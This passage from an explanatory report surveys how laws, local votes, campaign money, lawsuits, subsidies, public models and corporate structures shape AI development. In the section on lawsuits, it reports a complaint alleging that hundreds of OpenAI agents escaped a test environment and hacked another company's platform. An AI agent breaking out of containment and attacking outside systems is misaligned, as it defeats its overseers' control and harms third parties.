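A company that consults the public can set the answer aside, as OpenAI did with tailored political content. It can't do that with a law unless it is willing to pay the penalty or leave the market. Legislatures have passed many AI laws in the past few years, and they work in quite different ways:

| What the law does | Example | Who enforces it | What a developer must change |
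|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids a use | The EU AI Act's prohibited practices, since February 2025 | National authorities, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Remove the banned function |
| Forbids a way of pursuing a metric | California's companion chatbot law, since January 2026 | Injured users, who can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine |
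| Requires evidence before release | California's frontier AI law, SB 53, since January 2026 | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model |
| Lets local people decide | Votes on data centres in Ohio, November 2026 | Local planning officials | Build a smaller data centre, or build it elsewhere |

### Bans and design rules

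The AI Act bans systems that read people's emotions from their faces or voices in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A company therefore can't sell European schools an AI tutor that watches pupils for signs of boredom and livens up the lesson to keep them using it. OpenAI, with revenue of about $40 billion a year, could be fined up to $2.8 billion for breaking this ban.

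The Act also bans manipulative AI, but only if it seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that flatters users to keep them coming back would probably fall outside the ban, because a regulator would have to prove both conditions.

Rules on addictive design address the problem of engagement more directly. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and suggested that TikTok would have to change the basic design of its service. TikTok rejected the finding. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

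An early draft of California's companion chatbot law would have similarly stopped operators from giving out rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, to keep people engaged. Legislators removed this provision and kept the reminders. In 2026, Washington state passed a law that will bar operators from using manipulative techniques to keep minors engaged, starting in January 2027.

A law can bind all competitors at once, whereas an app that gives up infinite scroll on its own may lose users to a rival that keeps it. A law can also help people in a product market trap, because nobody has to quit alone. But none of these rules forbids the metric itself. An operator can send the required reminder every three hours and still choose between two versions of a chatbot by counting how many teenagers return the next day. To stop that, a regulator would have to see the company's A/B tests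 and launch decisions, which users' complaints don't reveal.

### Evidence before release

SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models. Before releasing a new one, a large developer has to publish a report that includes its assessment of catastrophic risks. A developer that ignored this could face a $1 million penalty. OpenAI earns that much in about 13 minutes, so the law relies heavily on developers wanting to avoid public embarrassment.

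The AI Act sets stricter rules for sensitive areas such as education. A company that sells a system for assessing pupils and steering their learning will have to manage the system's risks, document its accuracy and let people oversee it. These duties were set to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

SB 53 and the AI Act both require developers to state what their products are for. SB 53 requires them to state a model's "intended uses", and the AI Act bases its duties on a system's "intended purpose", which the provider defines. Neither law requires the purpose to be a good one. The maker of an AI tutor could meet every duty in the AI Act without showing that pupils learn more, whereas a medicines regulator would demand evidence that a drug benefits patients.

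### Votes on data centres

Voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026 and voted against data centres in 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Piqua and three other places banned all data centres. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

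These votes gave a say to people who live with a data centre's noise and may pay more for electricity, whether or not they use a chatbot. But a town can't vote on what the chips will compute. A data centre that trains models for cancer research makes the same noise as one that generates video adverts. A ban stops both, and the patients who might benefit from the research live elsewhere and have no vote.

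Many local decisions can also add up to a national policy that nobody chose. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that, the morning after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

Local ballots may become a less reliable guide to opinion. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman warns that AI will make citizens' initiatives much cheaper by drafting them, organising the signatures and persuading voters one at a time. Campaigners could then put far more questions on the ballot, with less public discussion of each.

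### Why so few laws set an aim

Legislators sometimes write an aim into law. The AI Act's first article mentions promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, but it imposes no duty on companies. China goes much further. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required services to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before launching a chatbot that could sway public opinion. This is a positive aim with strong enforcement, but the Communist Party chose it, and it is close to what Oakeshott feared from a state with a purpose of its own.

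American television offers a more democratic example. The Children's Television Act of 1990 required the broadcasting regulator to consider, at each licence renewal, whether the station had served children's educational needs. Nobody could enforce such a broad aim, and some stations claimed that cartoons such as *The Jetsons* were educational. In 1996 the regulator adopted a measurable proxy, three hours of educational programmes a week, but stations could game it by filling the hours without teaching much. In 2007 the broadcaster Univision paid $24 million after counting a soap opera about eleven-year-old twins as educational.

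A law requiring AI tutors to "improve learning" would run into the same problem. An inspector needs only one example to prove that a tutor reads pupils' faces, but proving that it fails to improve learning takes a trial with thousands of pupils to find out how they would have done without it. Meanwhile, the company could make its tutor look effective by selling mainly to schools whose pupils were already improving. Congress also had leverage over television stations because they needed a licence to broadcast. AI developers generally don't need one, and American courts are suspicious of laws that order a company to produce particular content.

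Limits are easier to pass as well as to enforce. A parent who wants no AI in schools and one who wants better AI in schools can both vote for a ban on flattering chatbots, even though they would never agree on what an AI tutor should be for.

Company law comes closer to enforcing a public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit written into the company's charter. But directors have a lot of discretion in how they balance the two, and only shareholders with a substantial holding can sue them over it.

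OpenAI also has a non-profit parent, which gives public officials more power over it. In October 2025 the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the company to restructure on several conditions. One was that its directors consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. But OpenAI wrote that mission itself, and "benefits all of humanity" is even harder to test than "improves learning".

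### What the midterms decided

Voters can also change who writes the laws. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, after the first campaign in which AI was a prominent issue.

AI was probably not a decisive issue in the election. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, compared with 22% for the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. Yet the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its messaging for almost half of the key races. AI seems to have mattered as part of other worries, such as electricity bills, jobs and corruption.

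Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. Hashim concludes that it did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres helped the party. The polls fit Hashim's view better, though a small group of voters who care intensely can still swing a close race.

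Even a decisive vote on AI would have been hard to interpret as a choice of aims, because a ballot with two names on it can't show whether a voter wants safer models, cheaper electricity or no chatbots in schools. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different types of Democrat won, with little consensus on AI among them.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in the first few months of 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, a much stronger limit than SB 53. On his early count, the Democrats could have 56 senators, so they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. They would also need President Trump's signature, or 67 senators and 290 members of the House to override a veto. Hashim's highest estimate for the House was 261. Trump has so far encouraged companies to police themselves,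 although he has said he is open to more safeguards.

### Who paid for the campaigns

AI companies' investors and executives spent heavily to avoid such a law. Leading the Future, a group of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in 2025 with more than $100 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) lists the group's backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. An opposing network, Public First, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules, and the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy arm.

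The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an analysis of campaign records for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The networks spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. He lost in June. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

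The industry's group did worse in November. It had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, and it lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered. Safety groups "won big", according to Hashim. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" in a statement quoted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). However, Public First is a rival of the industry's group, and Republicans had a terrible year in 2026 regardless of who paid for their adverts.

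Both sides' win rates can mislead, because a super PAC can improve its record by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Spending can also change how legislators vote without winning a seat, if they fear becoming the next target. Hashim thinks the November results have weakened that fear.

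In June, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that the company had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded political committee. It described Brockman's support for Leading the Future as personal and added that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also said that governments, researchers, workers and the public should shape AI's future, not any one company.

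The law distinguishes OpenAI's money from that of its president, Brockman, but this matters less to a candidate facing the adverts. Brockman helps to run OpenAI and owns a stake in it, so he gains if lighter regulation makes the company more valuable. OpenAI could reduce the suspicion by saying publicly which of the group's campaigns it disagrees with.

### Asking a court to do it

Nine days after the election, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The suit needs no new law. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

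The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid business practices that break other laws. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and developing artificial general intelligence.

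Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked another company's platform, which OpenAI discovered only days later. It also quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Using such warnings against the companies in court may discourage executives from giving them.

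One obstacle for the groups is that this law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves. The groups say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work, an argument California's Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case about a medical association. The companies can also point out that California's legislature considered frontier AI and chose, in SB 53, to require reports rather than a halt. The groups could answer that requiring companies to report a danger doesn't permit them to create it. Even so, a state judge may hesitate to stop an entire industry when elected legislators have declined to.

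State governments have made narrower demands. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values. This demand comes close to setting a positive aim for AI, but the judge would have to decide whose values count and how to tell whether a model is aligned with them.

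### Is the law too slow?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the first bans took effect almost four years after the proposal. Some people working on AI safety now doubt that legislation can arrive in time. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that by some estimates, AI able to train a more powerful successor by itself could arrive as soon as next summer. They still think it is too early to give up on policy, and note that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs.

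The AI Act is unusually slow because 27 countries had to agree on a law for almost every kind of AI. California's companion chatbot law took effect about 11 months after it was introduced, and Taiwan passed its anti-fraud act four months after its citizens' assembly met. A lawsuit can have an effect even sooner. After Florida's request to the court, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though it did not say the request was the reason.

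Legislators can also write laws that will still make sense when the models have changed, such as a ban on manipulating children. A ban on a particular technique may be out of date within a year. Legislators can also give an official the power to stop a release and leave the technical tests to her, though she could misuse that power. The objection that AI changes too fast for legislation is strongest against detailed rules for frontier models, and fairly weak against rules about how companies may treat their users.

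### Would development move elsewhere?

President Trump has a different objection. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in September he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about. On this view, a country that restricts AI gives up the benefits and gets the risks anyway, because someone else builds it.

Whether a company can escape a law by moving depends on whether the law applies to where it sells or where it operates. California's chatbot law protects people in California, so a company can't escape it by moving its engineers to Texas. The AI Act likewise covers anyone who sells in the EU. A company can refuse to sell there, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from Europe, but then it loses those customers. A town's ban on data centres is easy to escape, since the next county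 may want the tax revenue.

Limits on how powerful a model may become need international agreement because they are the hardest for one country to enforce alone. If one country forbids training a model, a company in another can still train it, and the model's effects will cross borders whether or not anyone sells it.

Very little international law holds AI developers to a public purpose. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which countries began signing in September 2024, is legally binding, but it lets each government choose how to deal with private companies. At the United Nations, a 40-member scientific panel provides governments with shared evidence, and the Global Dialogue lets them discuss AI but can't bind them.

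On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common minimum standards for frontier AI and common methods of checking risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He had warned in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated and nobody could verify them.

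Governments are paying attention to AI. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised it at the General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017. But UN Secretary-General Guterres can't require any of them to act, and the American approach differs from his. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) contrasts his call for independent oversight with an agreement, focused mainly on self-regulation, that Trump and several technology executives reached in September.

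Most of what Guterres asked for would limit AI, but the Barbados summit also came closer to setting an aim for it. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips so that every country could have a basic amount of computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants each country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. That would take money as well as rules, and the summit could only urge governments, companies and foundations to provide the money. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the one-year deadline.

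## How can public money and ownership steer what gets built?

Laws can stop a company from selling schools a manipulative AI tutor, but they rarely get anyone to build a good one. Governments mostly rely on money for that. They can pay for technology they want, build some of it themselves, own part of the companies that make it, or tax technology they don't want.

### Why innovation goes where it does

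The economics of directed technical change studies how prices, profits, taxes and professional prestige affect what companies and researchers choose to invent. Acemoglu (2023) points out in *Distorted Innovation* that Americans spend more than $30 billion a year on dietary supplements and about $10 billion on antibiotics, although no well-established study shows that the supplements work.

Acemoglu concentrates on two distortions that economists can measure: externalities, such as the pollution from petrol engines, and markups, the gap between a product's price and the cost of making it. Cures tend to have higher markups than prevention, so companies have more reason to develop them. One melanoma drug went on sale at $120,000 for a treatment that extends life by about four months. Acemoglu estimates that the market's ratio of curative to preventive technology is more than twice the ideal,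 and that correcting this would be worth 5% to 6% of health care consumption. He presents these figures as suggestive because they depend on uncertain estimates of markups.

Research follows need to some extent. Acemoglu found that, across 279 diseases, a 1% rise in a disease's burden in a country led to 0.11% more research on it.

Prestige is harder to measure, so Acemoglu leaves it out of his estimates, but it may matter a lot for AI. He suspects that AI researchers put too much effort into matching humans at existing tasks and too little into tools that help people work. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes benchmarks that measure what people and AI achieve together. A government could fund such benchmarks for far less than the cost of subsidising a whole industry.

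### What a subsidy can and can't fix

Suppose a developer can build one of two products at the same cost. Product A coaches children for entrance exams, and product B teaches weak readers.

| | Return to the developer | Return to society, including the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A: exam coach | 10 | 6 |
| B: reading tutor | 7 | 12 |

The exam coach benefits its developer more than society because the number of school places is fixed, so a coached child takes a place from someone else. Society gains more than the developer does from the reading tutor, since children who learn to read go on to earn more and need less help.

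Without a subsidy, the developer builds the coach (A), which is worth 6 to society, instead of the reading tutor (B), which is worth 12. Any subsidy above 3 for the tutor changes that choice. With a subsidy of 3.5, the developer earns 10.5 from the tutor, more than from the coach. The subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to the developer, but collecting taxes does some economic damage. If that damage is 30 cents per dollar, it comes to about 1, and society still gains about 5.

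But officials may misjudge the social values. Perhaps pupils play with the reading tutor and learn little, so it is really worth 4. The subsidy then replaces a product worth 6 with one worth 4, and the damage from taxation brings the loss to 3. If p is the probability that the tutor is worth 12, and it is otherwise worth 4, the subsidy is a good bet when

12p + 4(1 − p) − 1 > 6

which means when p is above 37.5%. Officials could be wrong more often than right and still do some good on average, because a success gains more than a failure loses. With a smaller gap between the two products, they would have to be right much more often.

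Officials can also misjudge what the developer would earn. If the exam coach would really earn 11, a subsidy of 3.5 isn't enough and the developer builds the coach anyway. If the reading tutor would have earned 10.5 without help, taxpayers give the developer 3.5 for doing what it already planned. Developers know these numbers better than officials do, and they have a strong incentive to describe the tutor as unprofitable.

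A subsidy may only need to be temporary. If each year's work on reading tutors raises their return by 1, the subsidy needed falls from 3 to zero over three years. Acemoglu and three colleagues made a similar argument about clean energy in 2012. As *Power Couple?* (2026) summarises it, a well-designed policy can redirect innovation towards clean technology, which then keeps its lead after the policy ends. A temporary subsidy works only if past progress in a field makes further progress there easier. In Acemoglu's data on medical research, that effect was small or absent, so support for preventive medicine might have to be permanent.

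### Steer the technology, or share the money?

Many economists would rather let companies choose the most productive technology and then redistribute the income. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in an early version of *Steering Technological Progress*, show that a government should always choose the technology that produces the most if it can move money between people at no cost. Otherwise, it may do better to accept slightly less output from a technology that raises poorer people's earnings.

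Suppose a delivery firm can buy self-driving vans or an AI navigator that makes its drivers more productive. The vans produce $100, of which workers get $20 and owners $80. The navigator produces $96, of which workers get $40 and owners $56. If no money is lost in transfers, the vans are better, because owners could give workers $20, leaving workers with $40 and owners with $60. But if a quarter of every dollar transferred is lost, owners have to give up about $27 for workers to receive $20, which leaves owners with about $53. The navigator is then better, because workers get the same $40 and owners get $56.

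In the new version, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) add that steering at first becomes more useful as AI makes labour less valuable, but that beyond a critical threshold its benefits shrink and redistribution becomes the better policy. If AI can do nearly every job more cheaply than a person, helping drivers find their way won't keep up their wages. Steering should then aim increasingly at human well-being instead of productivity, which again raises the question of what people want AI for.

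### Missions, purchases and taxes

A research mission pays for work towards a stated aim and leaves the methods to researchers. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools built on the US government's data and supercomputers. It is meant to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. In December 2025, the Department of Energy announced an initial $320 million for the mission. One year is too soon to judge progress towards a ten-year aim, and success may be hard to judge even in 2035 because there is no agreed measure of scientific productivity.

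Governments can also act as customers. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a proposal from One Project, an organisation that wants democratic control of the economy, suggests that public bodies commission AI for particular problems, such as tutors built for learning rather than screen time. Britain is trying something similar. In January 2026 the government announced AI tutoring tools for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year, with teachers helping to design them. They aren't due in schools until the end of 2027, so there are no results yet.

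A buyer that large could pay companies a fee for every pupil who improves on a test taken without AI. Companies would then compete to improve learning. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to supply their chatbots to US federal agencies for a nominal $1. At that price, the agencies can't expect the companies to build anything different.

Tax rules affect far more money, but they usually aren't written with any goal for AI. A US law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment, including AI chips, in the year they buy it, whether they use the chips to design medicines or video adverts. A profitable company that buys $100 million of chips can cut its tax bill by $21 million that year instead of spreading the saving over several years. Congress's estimators expect the deduction to cost the government about $360 billion over ten years.

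Such a tax break also makes machines cheaper relative to workers. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that labour is the most heavily taxed input in the economy, which encourages inventors to replace workers, and they call lower taxes on labour one of the most natural ways to steer technology. Lowering these taxes would not require officials to decide which inventions are good. But it would do little for the reading tutor, because it changes how much companies automate and doesn't affect what poor families can pay.

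### Public computers and a public model

Public AI means models or computing capacity funded with public money and run for public purposes. In July 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Researchers there have worked on spotting skin cancer in people with brown skin and detecting illness in dairy cows, which a chatbot company might not prioritize. Whoever allocates time on the machine decides what it is for, so a public computer needs a public way to set priorities. It also needs a budget. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, provides for a public computing cluster, but only if the legislature later appropriates the money.

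Switzerland went further and built a model, Apertus, which two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which has well under 100,000 speakers, and left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training. They published the model, the training code and the methods for rebuilding the training data, which is much more than most developers of notable models publish.

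Apertus roughly matched Llama 3.1, which Meta had released more than a year earlier, and was well behind the best commercial models. That probably rules it out for a company that wants an AI agent to write its software, but it matters less to a school. An AI tutor has to explain fractions, which models could already do before 2025. A school can also download Apertus, inspect it and keep the same version for as long as it likes, while a rented commercial model may change during the school year. Governments that need something stronger could start from a company's open model and pay only for the further training.

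But public funding doesn't guarantee that the public chooses the purpose. Researchers chose Apertus's aims of openness, legal compliance and support for many languages. These seem like good aims, but no Swiss voter or assembly ranked them above, for example, a better medical model.

### How the sums compare

Anthropic's securities filings give an idea of what private developers spend. The final prospectus for its share sale shows roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Leases alone came to $417 billion in the October filing (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September, or $194 million a day.

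| Public spending | Approximate amount | Time for the same sum to fall due at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, which developed Apertus (grants only, without computer time) | $25 million | 3 hours |
| Isambard-AI | $300 million | 38 hours |
| Genesis Mission, first announcement | $320 million | 40 hours |
| US National Institutes of Health, one year | $48 billion | 8 months |

Budgets like the first three are unlikely to let any government outspend companies on general-purpose AI. But the United States already spends tens of billions a year on medical research, so the small sums reflect political choices more than a lack of money. A government doesn't have to match private spending to influence it. In the reading tutor example, a subsidy of 3.5 redirected a developer that stood to earn 10. Public money will probably achieve the most on projects that are almost worthwhile for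 companies, and on the data, tests and small languages that companies neglect.

### Who can say no inside a company?

Subsidies and purchases influence a company from outside, while its legal form and shares determine who can change its aims from within. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the company's public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and adds that the company must also weigh the interests of people its conduct materially affects.

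The public benefit corporation form mainly protects directors who want to give up some profit. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. Ordinary directors who thought Musk was the wrong owner would still have had to accept his very high offer, while directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. But the form doesn't require directors to turn down such an offer. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly.

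Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust to make its directors take the mission seriously. In 2023, the Trust could choose one of the company's five directors, and this was due to rise to three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The Trust now fills three of the board's seven seats on its own, and ordinary shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, fill another three. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but Ortutay reports that a committee the founders are expected to control must consent to that person's appointment or removal.

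Suppose the trustees want to stop the launch of a model and the founders want to go ahead. The trustees can replace three directors but need four votes. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trustees can't remove them without the consent of the founders' committee. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. So the Trust can rely on its majority when the founders are divided or don't much mind the result, but may not be able to when they are united against it. Its power should grow over time, because the founders' special share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the group that holds it.

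Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, which makes them better judges of whether it should make a financial sacrifice than anyone whose wealth depends on the share price. But they choose their own successors, and the public cannot vote them out.

OpenAI's arrangement has roughly the opposite strengths. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the commercial company's directors, so on paper it has more control than Anthropic's Trust. But when it took its present form in October 2025, nearly the same people sat on both boards. It also received about 26% of the company, which gives it a lot of money to spend on public aims, and it promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. At the $852 billion valuation in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, each percentage point of the company is worth $8.5 billion. Because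 the Foundation can do more good if OpenAI makes more money, its directors have a respectable reason to favour revenue when it conflicts with caution.

### What selling shares changed

Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sale, but buyers got very little power in return. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google, both large business partners, have even less formal say because their stakes of 14.6% and 13.4% consist of shares without ordinary votes.

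The pressure to make money will come from other sources. Suppliers' contracts set when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner stresses that there is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence the company. Anthropic's bills may matter more. About $35 billion would fall due during a six-month pause, which Anthropic could afford, since Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the sale. But it can meet $900 billion in commitments only if customers keep paying more, so a long pause would threaten the company no matter how its directors were chosen.

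Going public also gives outsiders more information about a company. Gadinis expects investors' questions to bring out much more than the law requires. Without the filings, nobody outside Anthropic could have worked out how the board's seventh seat might decide a dispute. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public duties. If they do, the discount will give outsiders a rough estimate of how much investors think the mission costs them.

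### Giving the public a share

Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, they were worth about $75 billion, more than the US government spends on medical research in a year. The shares have no ordinary votes, so the fund couldn't make Anthropic build a reading tutor, for example, though it could pay for one.

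Other proposals would give citizens a claim that doesn't depend on a company's generosity. In 2021 Sam Altman suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and distributing the proceeds to every adult. At that closing price, the tax would raise about $38 billion from Anthropic, or roughly $140 for each American adult. Alaska has paid its residents dividends from an oil fund since 1982, and One Project takes this as evidence that such schemes last once people get used to them.

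One Project wants people to decide together how to spend an AI dividend. It cites Porto Alegre in Brazil, where residents helped to allocate up to $160 million in one year. People could divide an AI dividend in proportion to support for different aims, and fund the reading tutor without persuading any company to change its plans. A drawback is that citizens who receive a dividend gain from whatever makes AI companies profitable, including products that keep their own children online.

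One Project therefore also wants the public to own a "governing share" of large AI companies, through institutions independent of whichever government is in office. A governing share could change a company's aims directly, whereas a small stake can leave the public with money but almost no influence. The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 but accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

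A government can also hold a golden share, which gives it a veto over specified company decisions. The US president got one in US Steel in June 2025, when the government allowed a Japanese company to buy the firm. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after officials threatened to use the veto.

| Arrangement | What its holders can decide | What they can block |
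|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors can put some public benefit ahead of profit | A takeover they think harmful |
| Anthropic's Trust | Three directors, and the nomination of a fourth | A decision, if at least one other director agrees |
| OpenAI Foundation | Who directs the company, and how to spend its own wealth | Most things, by replacing directors |
| Public dividend | How to spend the money | Nothing |
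| Golden share | Nothing | The decisions on its list |
| Majority public ownership | Who directs the company, and so its aims | Almost anything |

### Could governments steer any better?

Keeping the steel plant open probably pleased its workers, but the same kind of power over an AI company would let a politician make it favour his supporters or drop a model whose output criticises him. INET, an economics institute, summarises two economists' view of the Intel stake as "creeping politicization of economic policy". Acemoglu acknowledges that corruption has spoiled much industrial policy, and that governments may make worse choices than markets.

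He replies that officials should correct distortions that anyone can check, such as pollution or a difference in markups, and leave companies to find the best technology. This would limit favouritism, but it helps less with AI tutors, because there is no agreed figure for the social value of a child's reading. The closest substitute is probably to pay for test results and have an independent body run the tests.

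One Project would have panels chosen by lottery steer what gets built. It also argues that public equity is necessary because American broadcasters successfully lobbied to remove the duties attached to their licences. But companies can also lobby whoever appoints the managers of a public shareholding. Panels chosen by lottery would make this harder, though they would depend on permanent staff for advice, and companies would soon identify those staff and could lobby them.

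An honest government can also follow a crude measure. The order that created the Genesis Mission describes a race for global technology dominance and compares the project to the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. A government that judges AI by its country's lead over China, or by economic growth, can neglect weak readers as much as a company that counts daily users. Goodhart's law applies to governments as well as companies. Acemoglu cites his own work with two colleagues, which found that incentives set from above had significantly distorted what academics at Chinese universities studied.

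Public funders can reduce this risk by specifying less. Acemoglu also cites evidence that the US Defense Department got more successful innovations from open-ended contracts than from its traditional ones, which tell companies what to make. A funder could ask for any method that helps weak readers and pay several teams to try, including teams that don't use AI. It would still have to decide that reading matters more than beating a rival country, and voters won't always agree.
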